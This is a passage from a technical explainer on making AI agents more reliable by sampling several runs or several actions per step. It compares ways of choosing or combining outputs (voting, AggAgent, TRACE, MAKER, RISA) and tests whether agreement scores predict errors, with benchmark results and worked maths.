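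The developers of Trae, a coding agent from ByteDance, tried this method and found that accuracy rose with the first few candidate patches, then fell as they added more. This was probably because the model had to compare more code in a single prompt, without running any of it. They replaced the method with a process that reduces the number of patches at each stage. It removes patches that fail the project's existing tests, groups the rest by syntax tree, and then uses selector agents that can inspect the project to vote on the remaining candidates.

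SWE-bench Verified has known faults, including tests that reject correct patches, so a high score on it is weak evidence of how well an agent fixes software. The scores are still useful for comparing selectors when all of them choose from the same patches and are judged by the same tests. Scores of complete systems, such as Augment's and Trae's leaderboard entries, also depend on which agents wrote the patches, so they cannot isolate the effect of the selector.

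### Writing a new answer from several runs

A model can also combine runs into a new output. The simplest version, solution aggregation, gives the model the final answers and asks for a better one. In summary aggregation, a model summarises each run and then receives all the summaries. Lee and colleagues propose a third version, AggAgent, in which the model investigates the runs as an agent would.

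AggAgent starts with the question and basic facts about each run, such as its length and the tools it used. It can retrieve the final answers, search a run for keywords and read a range of steps in full. It typically compares the answers first, then checks disputed claims against the original tool responses. This avoids loading every run into the prompt, which would be impossible when each contains hundreds of thousands of tokens.

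AggAgent did best on long reports. On HealthBench-Hard, a set of difficult medical questions, GLM-4.7-Flash scored 8.7 with a single run, 9.9 with its most confident run and 28.0 with AggAgent. A version that had to select one existing run did much worse on such tasks, since the good parts of a report are often spread over several runs. On the three short-answer benchmarks, AggAgent averaged 54.9%, 63.8% and 69.6% for the three models in the earlier table, which is 4.6, 1.8 and 1.3 points more than taking the most confident run. This is a small advantage on 455 questions. The paper's overall averages make voting look weaker, because they use single-run scores for the three benchmarks where voting was not applied.

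AggAgent added 5.7% to the cost of eight runs, slightly less than half the cost of one run. Solution aggregation added 3.7%, and summary aggregation added 41%, more than the cost of three runs. AggAgent also works when a provider hides the model's reasoning, though its average score then fell by 2.8 points for GLM-4.7-Flash and by almost nothing for MiniMax-M2.5.

Because AggAgent writes its own answer, it can be right when every run is wrong. When MiniMax-M2.5 combined runs by the weaker GLM-4.7-Flash, its accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus exceeded the runs' oracle accuracy. But AggAgent can replace a correct answer with a wrong one, and its results depend on the model that combines the runs. In the *TRACE* experiments, AggAgent with Qwen3-32B averaged 68.9% on long search tasks, below the 75.5% of a plain vote. On one set of shorter search questions, AggAgent scored 29.3% with Qwen2.5-14B and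 43.6% with Qwen3-32B, while a vote scored 47.2%. An operator who lacks a strong model to combine the runs may do better with a plain vote.

### Learning to choose from labelled runs

*TRACE* describes a small trained model that selects one existing run based on the evidence behind its answer. Suppose three runs name the same person after reading one search result, while two others name someone else after reading several pages that support each other. A vote counts only the answers, so the first person wins three to two. TRACE is designed to take the difference in evidence into account.

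It starts by turning all the runs of a question into a graph. Each search query and each piece of text that the agent read is a node. Links connect a query to the text it found and to the queries before and after it. For short search tasks, the program also links identical passages in different runs. For long browsing tasks, it links passages from the same document. When different runs of gpt-oss-120B read passages from the same document, 74% of the pairs contained different text, so matching exact passages would have missed them.

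A text-embedding model gives each node a starting vector. The program then updates the vectors four times, using those of neighbouring nodes:

$$h_v \leftarrow \mathrm{LN}\!\left(h_v + \mathrm{GELU}\!\left(\sum_r \Big(W_r \operatorname*{mean}_{u \in N_r(v)} h_u + b_r\Big)\right)\right)$$

Here $h_v$ is the vector of node $v$, and $N_r(v)$ is the set of nodes connected to $v$ by links of type $r$. Training sets the weights $W_r$ and $b_r$. GELU is a standard function that lets the model learn more than weighted averages, and LN rescales the result. After these updates, a passage's vector includes information about what other runs found in the same document.

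TRACE then scores each answer using the updated vectors from the run that produced it, giving more weight to the steps most relevant to that answer. The vote enters the score as two numbers, $\ln(1+n_a)$ and $n_a/k$, where $n_a$ is the number of runs that returned answer $a$ and $k$ is the number of runs with a usable answer. An answer with four votes out of five gets 1.61 and 0.8, and one with a single vote gets 0.69 and 0.2. Two runs with the same answer can still have different scores because they found different evidence. When the program merged runs with the same answer into one candidate, accuracy on long tasks fell from 78.6% to 76.3%.

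The table compares selectors on 16 runs per question. The long-search column averages results on BrowseComp-Plus, FRAMES (questions that draw on several documents) and GAIA, with runs by two models. The other columns use seven sets of shorter questions, with runs by a base version of Qwen2.5-14B and by a version further trained on successful searches. For the three methods that produce a new answer, Qwen3-32B wrote that answer.

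| Selector | Long search | Short search, base model | Short search, trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 59.7% | 29.5% | 38.8% |
| Plurality | 75.5% | 42.6% | 47.2% |
| Confidence-weighted | 76.7% | 43.0% | 47.3% |
| Fewest tool calls | 73.4% | 33.2% | 44.4% |
| Solution aggregation | 76.6% | 43.9% | 48.0% |
| Summary aggregation | 77.0% | 43.7% | 46.7% |
| AggAgent | 68.9% | 41.5% | 43.6% |
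| TRACE | 78.6% | 45.2% | 49.2% |

TRACE beat the vote by 3.1 points on long search tasks. Oracle accuracy was 90.9%, so the vote captured about half of the possible improvement over a single run and TRACE about 61%. GAIA makes up a third of the average but has only 103 questions, so one question changes its score by about a point. On gpt-oss-120B's GAIA runs, the confidence-weighted vote beat TRACE by one question.

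The links between runs account for much of the result. Without them, the learned selector's accuracy on long tasks fell to 72.7%, below that of a plain vote, even though the selector still received the vote counts.

The links help less when the runs repeat each other's searches. For two models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, 83% to 87% of the passages retrieved by either of two runs of the same question appeared in both. TRACE beat the vote by only 0.7 points on one model's runs and 0.3 on the other's. Solution aggregation scored higher than TRACE on three of the six sets of short-search runs, including the sets from these two models.

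Better selection can also replace some of the sampling. On the base model's short-search runs, TRACE scored 43.3% with eight runs, and a vote scored 43.6% with 64. The eightfold difference overstates the reduction in runs, because a vote over 16 runs already reached 42.6%. The long tasks give a more cautious estimate of about half as many runs, since TRACE scored 75.3% with eight and the vote scored 75.5% with 16.

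Choosing among finished runs with TRACE takes little compute. It processed 3,125 questions in 0.27 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 3.3 processor-hours for solution aggregation and 33 for summary aggregation. The estimate for AggAgent was 70 hours, which includes restarts and unusual delays. TRACE spent most of its time computing the text embeddings.

Obtaining labels is the main expense. The long-search version was trained on 2,655 questions with 16 runs each, or more than 42,000 runs marked right or wrong. The short-search version used over 101,000 questions. Each version worked on runs by several models without retraining, so a new model may not need new labels. But the tests covered only search tasks, and there is no evidence that a selector trained on them would work for invoices or code.

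### Which selector to use

The right selector depends first on the output. The table gives a starting point for an operator without a large set of labelled runs.

| Output | Selector to try first | If it gives no clear winner |
|---|---|---|
| Short answer or amount | Plurality, compared with confidence weighting in a pilot | A model that can read the runs, or escalation |
| Record | Vote on the whole record | Joint votes on linked fields, then a run that contains the winners |
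| Unordered list | Vote on each item | Escalation of items near the threshold |
| Ranked list | Borda count, or first places if only the top item matters | More runs |
| Code patch | Tests, then a vote over groups of similar patches | An agent that can inspect and run the project |
| Long report | A strong model that combines the runs | The medoid |

A pilot like the earlier one, with ten runs on each of 80 disputes, provides 800 labelled runs. That is too few to train something like TRACE, but enough for a rough comparison of simple rules. If the operator saved each run's confidence along with its answer, they can test every rule on the saved data without running the agent again. If two rules differ on only three or four disputes, the simpler one is the better choice.

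When the operator can afford only a few runs, counting votes is hard to beat because it costs nothing extra. With eight or more runs, improving the selector may be worth more than adding runs. Going from 8 to 16 runs raised the vote's accuracy on the long search tasks by 1.7 points and doubled the cost, while AggAgent's investigation costs about as much as half a run. Whichever selector the operator uses, the program should save the original answers and their counts, because a model that picks or writes the final answer may produce one that few or no runs supported, and the operator needs the counts to notice when this happens.

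## Voting at individual steps while the agent is working

Choosing among finished runs cannot correct a mistake made early in a run. An operator can instead hold a vote at each step of a single run. The program samples several possible next actions from the same state, executes the most common one, adds the tool's response to the state, and samples again.

In the earlier dispute with two possible answers, the agent opens the right contract 70% of the time. It then reports the correct amount 80% of the time if it opened the right contract and 10% of the time if it opened the wrong one. A vote over five full runs was right 66.5% of the time. If the program instead takes a vote over five samples at each step, the agent opens the right contract 84% of the time and returns the correct amount 79% of the time overall. Full reruns do worse because answers from runs that opened the wrong contract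 still count in the vote on the amount.

Step voting also needs fewer precautions, because the program never executes the losing proposals. It can sample five refund requests and send only one. But the winning action takes effect immediately, so an operator who wants to check the final output before any payments or emails go out still has to queue them.

### When the state misleads every sample

Step voting lowers accuracy when the model usually opens the wrong contract. If the model opens the right one only 40% of the time, voting at both steps reduces accuracy from 38% to 30%. Once the wrong contract is in the agent's state, every later sample depends on it. In this example, at least four of the five samples of the amount will then agree on the wrong figure 92% of the time. The operator sees a high agreement score, and there are no other runs whose disagreement would warn of the error.

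*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) has a simple model of this problem. With probability $q$, a shared failure raises the error rate of every sample from $p_0$ to $r$. If $E_n(e)$ is the chance that most of $n$ samples are wrong when each is wrong with probability $e$, the vote's error rate is

$$(1-q)\,E_n(p_0) + q\,E_n(r)$$

Suppose that 5% of states are misleading, and that a sample is wrong 80% of the time in those states and 10% of the time elsewhere. Nine votes reduce the error rate from 13.5% to 5.0%, but more votes don't reduce it further, because in the misleading states they only make the wrong answer more likely to win. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) derives a similar floor on the error rate for errors that are correlated to varying degrees. With a 5% error rate at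 each step, only 36% of 20-step runs would avoid a mistake.

### How large a lead the winner needs

Long tasks require very high accuracy at each step. An agent that is right 90% of the time at each step has a 0.00003 chance of getting 100 steps right. A five-vote majority at every step raises this to 0.42.

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a stricter rule in a system called MAKER. The program keeps sampling until one answer is $k$ votes ahead of every other. To see how reliable this is, suppose there are two possible answers, each sample is independent, and the correct answer has probability $p$. If the correct answer wins after $j$ wrong votes, it has received $j+k$ votes, and that exact sequence of votes has probability $p^{j+k}(1-p)^j$. Now swap every vote in the sequence. The wrong answer wins instead, and the new sequence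 has probability $p^j(1-p)^{j+k}$. The first probability is $\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$ times the second, whatever the value of $j$ or the order of the votes. Every sequence that ends in a correct win has exactly one such partner, so the same ratio holds for the totals:

$$\frac{P(\text{correct wins})}{P(\text{wrong wins})} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k$$

One of the two answers eventually wins, so the two probabilities add up to one, and

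$$P(\text{correct wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

The chance of getting $s$ steps right is this number to the power $s$. The table gives the results for $p = 0.9$.

| Lead required ($k$) | One step right | 100 steps right | Average votes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | 0.900 | 0.00003 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.29 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 0.9986 | 0.87 | 3.7 |
| 5 | 0.99998 | 0.998 | 6.2 |

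A five-vote majority that stops once one answer has three votes uses 3.3 votes on average. Continuing until one answer leads by three votes uses only slightly more votes and doubles the chance of finishing 100 steps without an error, because the extra votes go to the steps where the samples disagree.

Longer tasks need only a slightly larger lead. At $p = 0.9$, making a task a hundred times longer raises the required lead by about two votes. Accuracy at each step matters much more. For a 90% chance of getting 100 steps right, a lead of four is enough at $p = 0.9$, which takes about five votes per step. At $p = 0.6$, the lead has to be 17, which takes about 85. If there are only two answers and $p$ is below one half, a larger lead makes the wrong answer more likely to win, as extra runs do in an ordinary vote.

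### MAKER's million steps

Meyerson and colleagues tested MAKER on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. For each move, MAKER prompted OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini with the general strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model returned the next move and the resulting position. With a required lead of three votes, MAKER made every move correctly.

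This took at least three responses per move, or more than 3.1 million in total. At a tenth of a cent per response, that would cost about \$3,100. Meyerson and colleagues chose the model by measuring error rates on a sample of moves and estimating the price of the whole task. GPT-4.1 mini is not a reasoning model, but its error rate was comparable to those of reasoning models, and it was thousands of dollars cheaper than the other commercial options.

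The result depends on very small steps and a known procedure. A short program can solve the puzzle, so the researchers knew the correct move at every step and could measure accuracy in advance. *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), the announcement from Cognizant, whose laboratory led the work, describes MAKER as executing "a known plan" and suggests uses in hospitals, factories and government. Much of the work in those settings is deciding what to do next, which this experiment left out. In a preliminary test, Meyerson and colleagues let the model break multiplication problems into parts itself, with votes on each split. It solved all the five-digit problems and about 95% of the six-digit ones.

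MAKER also discards any response that is longer than 750 tokens or has the wrong format, and samples another. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones. When the program repaired badly formatted responses instead of discarding them, more steps had two wrong answers in their first two votes. Repairing a response saves a sample, but it may let in an answer from a response whose reasoning had already gone wrong.

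The third assumption is that the correct answer is the most likely one at every step. In two passes over the same 10,000 moves, no move was wrong both times, which is encouraging. But move 10,241 took 18 votes. The prompt listed the disks on each peg from bottom to top, and in the published wrong responses the model mistook the bottom disk of one peg for the top one. Two wrong answers competed with the correct one. In both, the model moved disk 13 to the same peg, but it wrote the resulting position differently, so the program counted them separately. Comparing only the moves would have combined their votes and reduced the correct answer's lead.

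When a step takes many votes to settle, the winning answer is more likely to be wrong than the formula implies. The formula treats a score of 12 to 9 as evidence as strong as 3 to 0, because both leads are three and it assumes that $p$ is known. But 12 to 9 suggests that $p$ is only about 0.57 at this step, and at that value a lead of three picks the correct answer just 70% of the time. An operator should therefore limit the number of votes per step and escalate when a step reaches the limit.

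*Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) describes another case where step voting worked. A model computed MD5, a standard checksum, through 196 dependent calls, and other copies of the model did the arithmetic. The program took three samples of each operation and used the majority value, sampling again if there was a tie. This suppressed occasional arithmetic slips, such as subtracting the wrong multiple of $2^{32}$. The program did not use voting to correct the model that decided which operation came next.

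### Steps without a single right answer

On a website, several next actions may be equally good, and a bad one may look reasonable. In *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents*, Lee, Erdogan and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-120B on web tasks and held a vote at every step, after a second model had grouped actions that meant the same thing. The table shows the share of tasks completed on WebArena-Lite (165 tasks of roughly 8 to 12 steps) and Online-Mind2Web (300 tasks averaging 17 steps).

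| Samples per step | WebArena-Lite | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38.8% | 22.6% |
| 5 | 42.4% | 20.2% |
| 10 | 43.2% | 17.9% |
| 20 | 43.0% | 15.1% |

Voting helped on the shorter tasks but levelled off at ten samples. On the longer tasks, it made the agent steadily worse while using up to 21 times as many tokens. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues suggest this happened because similar actions still split the vote. Repetition may also have contributed, because with 20 samples the vote nearly always picks the same action in the same state. An agent whose click has no effect may therefore keep clicking, while an agent using a single random sample might try something else. The Online-Mind2Web figures come from one pass through the tasks, with a model judging success, but a fall of 7.5 points is probably too large to be chance.

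Asking a model to choose among the proposed actions worked better on the longer tasks. With five samples per step, one such call raised the success rate on Online-Mind2Web from 20.2% to 27.4% and used 8% more tokens. On WebArena-Lite it added 0.4 points. The model sometimes overruled a correct action that nearly all the samples had proposed. Lee, Erdogan and colleagues therefore developed CATTS, which calls the model only when the votes are spread widely or the top two actions are nearly tied. With five samples, the program executes the winner of a 4 to 1 split but asks the model to choose when the split is 2, 2 and 1. CATTS beat plain voting by up to 11.8 points.

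### RISA: comparing proposals and whole attempts

Agents that fix software face the same difficulty, and their final patches are also hard to compare. Chen, Nian and colleagues (2026), in *Disagree to Explore, Agree to Commit*, measured agreement inside the model instead of in its text. Their system, RISA, works with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks called experts and use only a few of them for each token. RISA records how much weight each expert received while the model processed an action or a patch, and converts the weights into shares that add up to one. To compare two sets of shares, it takes the smaller of the two shares for each expert and adds these up to get the overlap $m$. The similarity is then

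$$\frac{m}{2-m}$$

which is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they have no experts in common. Two commands with different wording can therefore count as similar. The operator needs access to the model's internal data, which most commercial services do not provide.

At each step, RISA samples 16 proposed actions from the same state. While the agent is still reading files and running commands, RISA picks the proposal least similar to the agent's recent actions. Once at least two of the 16 proposals are code edits, it favours edits that resemble the others. RISA makes four separate attempts at each task and submits the patch most similar to the rest, comparing only the quarter of each patch's tokens that were least predictable to the model.

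Agreement among siblings was a weak predictor of which of them would succeed. Chen, Nian and colleagues measured this with AUROC, the probability that a score ranks a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is chance. Average similarity to the siblings scored 0.56, and RISA's full formula for choosing edits scored 0.52, which is indistinguishable from chance. Siblings share almost all of their evidence, so they tend to agree whether or not they are right. RISA therefore ignores sibling agreement during exploration. However, the siblings with known outcomes were all edits, so exploratory actions were not tested directly.

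Agreement across the four separate attempts was more useful, with an AUROC of 0.66 for ranking good patches above bad ones. An appendix reports a lower AUROC, 0.58, for what appears to be a broader set of pairs. The table compares ways of choosing the final patch on SWE-bench Verified. The first column of results averages two sizes of gpt-oss, each at three levels of reasoning effort. "Text consensus" picks the patch whose changed lines overlap most with those of the other patches.

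| Rule for the final patch | gpt-oss | Qwen3.6-35B |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 44.9% | 41.7% |
| Text consensus | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| RISA | 48.2% | 45.2% |
| Text consensus, with RISA breaking ties | 48.3% | 45.6% |
| At least one patch correct | 60.9% | 50.6% |

RISA achieved about a fifth of the possible improvement on gpt-oss. It scored 0.2 points higher than text consensus (95% interval −0.8 to 1.2), so an operator without access to the model's internals can do about as well by comparing the patches' text.

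All of these rules chose from the same attempts, so the gain from 44.9% to 48.2% comes entirely from the final choice. To measure the effect of choosing among siblings, Chen, Nian and colleagues also ran attempts on 200 tasks with only one sample per step. For gpt-oss-120B, choosing among siblings lowered the average attempt's success rate from 53.5% to 49.9% and oracle accuracy from 71.9% to 65.3%. Text consensus with RISA breaking ties scored 55.3% with or without this step. For gpt-oss-20B, the same rule reached about 51.0% without choosing among siblings, while the full RISA system reached 50.5%.

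The 16 siblings therefore added little or nothing to the final result, and they used about 16 times as many tokens for proposed actions. The time per step only doubled, because the samples ran in parallel and shared cached text. The siblings did help the agent finish, raising the share of attempts that produced any patch from 79% to 94% on 80 hard tasks.

One reason for the weak result may be that repetition is a symptom of being stuck. The complete attempts with the most repetition succeeded 5.4% of the time, compared with 33.8% for those with the least. But among edits proposed at the same step, those least like the agent's recent actions were no more likely to succeed.

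### Where to vote

Step voting suits steps that have one correct output that a program can match, such as reading an amount from a contract or converting a currency. The operator can test whether voting will help by returning to saved states from the pilot, sampling ten next actions from each, and asking a person to mark the correct ones. If the correct action is usually the most common one, a vote will help. If a kind of step fails this test, more votes will make the results worse, and the operator should change the tool or the instructions, or escalate those steps.

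Whole-run voting is better when many routes lead to the same result, or when the right next action is unclear until the work is finished. Most software repair and open-ended research is like this. Separate runs also give the operator an agreement score for the whole task, which a single run cannot provide even with voting at every step.

The two methods can be combined, but five runs with five samples at every step would generate 25 proposals per step. It makes more sense to use the extra samples only at the few steps where the agent is unsure. Mao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *EGSS*, found that at most steps a coding agent had little doubt about which tool to use next. Their system explores several options only at the uncertain steps, and a trained model judges them. It then builds a set of tests from all the attempts, removes the patches that fail too many of them, and has several models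 vote on the rest. On SWE-bench Verified, this raised the share of issues solved by Kimi-K2-Instruct from 63.2% to 72.2%, using over 28% fewer tokens than earlier methods that sampled many attempts. The comparison does not separate the effect of the step-level search from that of the tests and the final vote.

For the invoice agent, a sensible combination would be five separate runs, with a vote inside each run only at the step that extracts the amount from the contract. That vote removes reading errors, and the separate runs can still disagree about which contract to use.

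## Measuring agreement and testing whether it predicts errors

Suppose five runs of the invoice agent return 120 three times, 95 once and 130 once. The agreement score is 0.6. It would also be 0.6 if the runs had returned 120 three times and 95 twice, although 95 would then be only one vote behind. Other scores computed from the same votes can distinguish these two cases.

### Scores computed from the runs

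Pairwise agreement is the share of pairs of runs that gave the same answer. If $n_a$ of the $k$ runs return answer $a$, it is

$$A = \sum_a \binom{n_a}{2} \Big/ \binom{k}{2}$$

Five runs form ten pairs. When the votes split 3-1-1, only the three pairs among the runs that returned 120 match, so the score is 0.3.

Entropy measures how widely the votes are spread:

$$H = -\sum_a \frac{n_a}{k} \log_2 \frac{n_a}{k}$$

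The entropy of the answers is zero when all the runs agree and rises as their answers become more spread out. For five runs split 3-1-1, it is $-0.6\log_2 0.6 - 2 \times 0.2\log_2 0.2$, or 1.37 bits.

| Split of five votes | Share of top answer | Pairwise agreement | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 4-1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.72 |
| 3-2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.97 |
| 3-1-1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.37 |
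| 2-1-1-1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.92 |
| 1-1-1-1-1 | 0.2 | 0 | 2.32 |

Semantic entropy uses the same formula after a program groups the outputs by meaning. The outputs "120", "€120.00", "120 EUR", "EUR 120" and "95" have an entropy of 2.32 bits as raw text and 0.72 bits after grouping. The original version weights each group by the model's token probabilities. Discrete semantic entropy counts the runs in each group instead, so it needs only the outputs.

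Mehta also counted distinct action sequences, which works even when final outputs are hard to compare. But a run with a small detour counts as a completely different sequence. The earlier runs A, B and C count as three sequences, although A and C differ by only one step. Longer runs also have more chances to differ. In Mehta's data, the rank correlation between a question's average number of steps and its number of distinct sequences was 0.50 to 0.74, depending on the model.

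### Small samples exaggerate agreement

Suppose that a model returns two answers equally often and an operator samples three runs. All three agree a quarter of the time, for a score of 1. Otherwise they split 2-1, for a score of 2/3. The average score is therefore

$$\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times \tfrac23 = 0.75$$

although neither answer has a probability above 0.5. An operator who accepts any unanimous set of three would accept a quarter of such tasks.

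Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *When Does Consensus Mean Correctness?*, prove that this bias is general. On average, the most probable answer's share of the votes equals its true probability. The agreement score is the largest share any answer receives, so it is never lower than the most probable answer's share, and it is higher whenever another answer wins by luck. In their example, where the answers have probabilities 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is on average 0.17 too high with two runs and 0.04 too high with eight. Scores based on different numbers of runs are therefore not directly comparable.

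Pairwise agreement avoids this bias. For any number of runs, its average equals the probability that two fresh runs agree. In the example with two equally likely answers, pairwise agreement is 1 a quarter of the time and 1/3 otherwise, which averages to the correct value of 0.5. Entropy makes the runs look too certain, averaging 0.69 bits in this example when the true value is 1 bit. But no score can correct for an unlucky sample, so three runs that agree by chance still get a perfect score on all three measures.

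### Testing a score on tasks with known answers

To find out whether a score predicts errors, an operator needs tasks with known answers. Suppose that a company runs its agent five times on each of 100 old disputes and groups them by agreement score:

| Score | Disputes | Vote right | Accuracy at this score | Coverage if the threshold is here | Error rate among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
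| 1.0 | 40 | 36 | 90% | 40% | 10.0% |
| 0.8 | 20 | 16 | 80% | 60% | 13.3% |
| 0.6 | 20 | 12 | 60% | 80% | 20.0% |
| 0.4 | 20 | 6 | 30% | 100% | 30.0% |

AUROC measures how often a dispute the vote gets right has a higher score than one it gets wrong, counting each tie as half. The vote is right on 70 disputes and wrong on 30, which makes 2,100 pairs of one right and one wrong. The right one has the higher score in 1,456 pairs, and the two tie in 388, so the AUROC is $(1456 + 388/2)/2100 = 1650/2100$, or 0.79.

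Calibration error shows whether the score can be used as a probability. The usual version, expected calibration error, is the average gap between score and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. Here the groups at 1.0 and 0.4 each have a gap of 0.1 and the other two have no gap, so the error is $0.4 \times 0.1 + 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.06$.

A score can have a good AUROC and still be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.79 but ruin the calibration. Giving every dispute a score of 0.7 would make the calibration error zero, but identical scores can't help decide which disputes to escalate.

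The last two columns show selective risk against coverage. If $\ell_i$ is 1 when the output for task $i$ is wrong and 0 when it is right, the selective risk at threshold $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \ell_i\,\mathbf{1}(s_i \geq \tau)}{\sum_i \mathbf{1}(s_i \geq \tau)}$$

This curve is the most useful test for an operator because it gives the error rate at each possible threshold. AUROC averages over the whole ranking, including parts where nobody would set a threshold.

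### Mehta's results on HotpotQA

Mehta applied these tests to 200 HotpotQA questions, running each of four models ten times per question. An answer counted as right if it contained the reference answer or was contained in it. The last two columns show the results when the operator accepts an answer only if three runs agree.

| Model | Single run | Vote over 3 | Vote over 10 | Accuracy when 3 agree | Coverage |
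|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81.5% | 82.2% | 83.5% | 87.8% | 61.8% |
| GPT-5 | 79.6% | 80.1% | 80.5% | 88.1% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 73.6% | 75.6% | 78.0% | 87.2% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.2% | 72.3% | 71.7% | 73.4% | 64.7% |

Voting helped little, even with ten runs. Keeping only the questions on which all three runs agreed raised accuracy by 6 to 14 points for three models but by only 1.2 points for Gemini, an exception that the paper's abstract leaves out. The answers themselves did not improve. The table implies that the vote was still right on 62% to 73% of the questions set aside, so a person reviewing them would mostly be confirming correct answers.

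Some of the disagreement was probably only in the wording. If three answers really differ, at most one can be right, so choosing among them without other evidence should succeed no more than a third of the time. But Mehta's figures imply that on questions with three different answers, the chosen answer was right about 44% of the time for Llama, 69% for GPT-5, 70% for Claude and 76% for Gemini. Either the program counted different wordings of the same answer as disagreement, or the lenient marking accepted answers that weren't equivalent to the reference. The wording did vary a lot, since Claude's accuracy fell from 81.5% to 43.6% when Mehta required an exact match with the reference.

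This may explain why answer agreement didn't predict accuracy for Gemini, which did no better when its answers matched than when all three differed. The number of distinct action sequences predicted its accuracy much better. Gemini was right on 86.5% of questions where ten runs produced at most two distinct sequences and on 41.2% of those with at least four. Accepting only the first group would have covered 61% of the questions.

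In Mehta's results, the score with the highest AUROC was answer entropy for Claude (0.62), GPT-5 (0.69) and Llama (0.71), and the number of distinct sequences for Gemini (0.78). Zhang and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.85 on the GPT-4.1 samples. Mehta's figures are somewhat optimistic because he chose the best score for each model using the same questions he evaluated it on. They are also imprecise. Claude had only 33 wrong votes, so the 95% interval for its AUROC is roughly 0.51 to 0.73.

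The difference between 0.62 and 0.78 is large in practice. Mehta's rule for Gemini flagged 43 questions and caught 31 errors, while his rule for Claude flagged 88 and caught 21.

The calibration errors were 0.148 for Claude, 0.153 for GPT-5, 0.172 for Gemini and 0.090 for Llama, so agreement scores on this benchmark differed from actual accuracy by 9 to 17 points on average. The same score can also correspond to different accuracy on different kinds of question. In a subset of 100 questions, Llama's answers agreed less on comparison questions, many of which ask for a yes or no, than on questions that required following a chain of facts (62.4% against 76.6%), but its accuracy was slightly higher on the comparisons (80.0% against 75.7%).

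### Consistent errors and lucky disagreements

Mehta divided the questions by whether the runs were consistent and whether the vote was right. "Consistent" means at most two distinct action sequences in ten runs, and "inconsistent" means at least four. The table counts questions out of 200 and omits those with exactly three sequences.

| Model | Consistent, right | Consistent, wrong | Inconsistent, right | Inconsistent, wrong |
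|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 135 | 20 | 21 | 11 |
| GPT-5 | 123 | 18 | 15 | 14 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 104 | 18 | 28 | 38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 50 | 11 | 76 | 28 |

A filter based on sequences would accept the errors in the second column, which make up 61% of Claude's errors but only 25% of Llama's. The third column shows needless escalation. For Llama, escalating every inconsistent question would send 52% of the questions to a person, and the vote would already be right on nearly three quarters of those.

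Mehta attributes Gemini's poor result with the answer filter to its consistent errors. The table does not support this, because Gemini and GPT-5 have the same number of consistent errors. In addition, the filter compares answers, while the table compares actions. Gemini gave three matching wrong answers on about 17% of the questions, almost twice the 9% that the table counts as consistent errors.

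### Hard questions or bad runs?

Hard questions produce both disagreement and errors, so agreement might predict errors only because it reflects difficulty. To check this, Mehta measured each question's difficulty by the four models' average accuracy on it. The table shows how much more accurate each model was on consistent questions than on inconsistent ones, in percentage points.

| Model | All questions | Easy (132) | Medium (32) | Hard (36) |
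|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 16.5 | 34.3 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 | −0.5 | 6.4 | −5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 | −5.6 |

Much of the gap disappears when questions of similar difficulty are compared, though some comparisons have as few as six questions on one side. The negative gaps on hard questions are partly due to marking errors. For example, "Pasek and Paul" was marked wrong because the reference was "Pasek & Paul". When Mehta marked answers by the words they shared with the reference, all four gaps on hard questions became positive, at 9 to 16 points.

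He also controlled for difficulty statistically. The correlation between the number of sequences and accuracy was then −0.49 for Gemini, −0.16 for GPT-5 and Llama, and 0.01 for Claude. Since the measure of difficulty includes each model's own results, this control may also have removed some of the real effect.

A score that only detects task difficulty can still help an operator decide which tasks to escalate, but it can't separate successful from failed runs of the same task. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two tasks from Django. An agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. Scoring every run by its task's failure rate gives an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, but exactly 0.5 within either task, because all ten runs have the same score. On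 a full benchmark, a predictor based only on how often each model failed each task reached an AUROC of 0.945 but was still at chance within tasks.

An agreement score has the same limitation, since it gives one value to the whole set of runs. It can indicate that a dispute needs an accountant, but not which run to stop. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor by Ge and colleagues that doesn't require running the agent. It used only the text of the issue and reached an AUROC of 0.786 on SWE-bench Verified. Mehta's figures come from different tasks, so they are not directly comparable, but an operator should check that agreement outperforms such a predictor before paying for five runs.

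### Whether early disagreement is a warning

If early disagreement predicts failure, an operator could escalate before the runs finish. Llama's ten runs had diverged by the second step on half of the questions, compared with 4% to 6% for Claude and GPT-5. Llama was right on 71.7% of the questions where its runs diverged early and 85.8% of those where they diverged later.

But when Mehta used agreement at the second step to predict whether the final vote would be right, the AUROC was only 0.60 for Claude, 0.58 for Gemini, 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.49 for Llama. Runs may start with different searches and still find the same documents.

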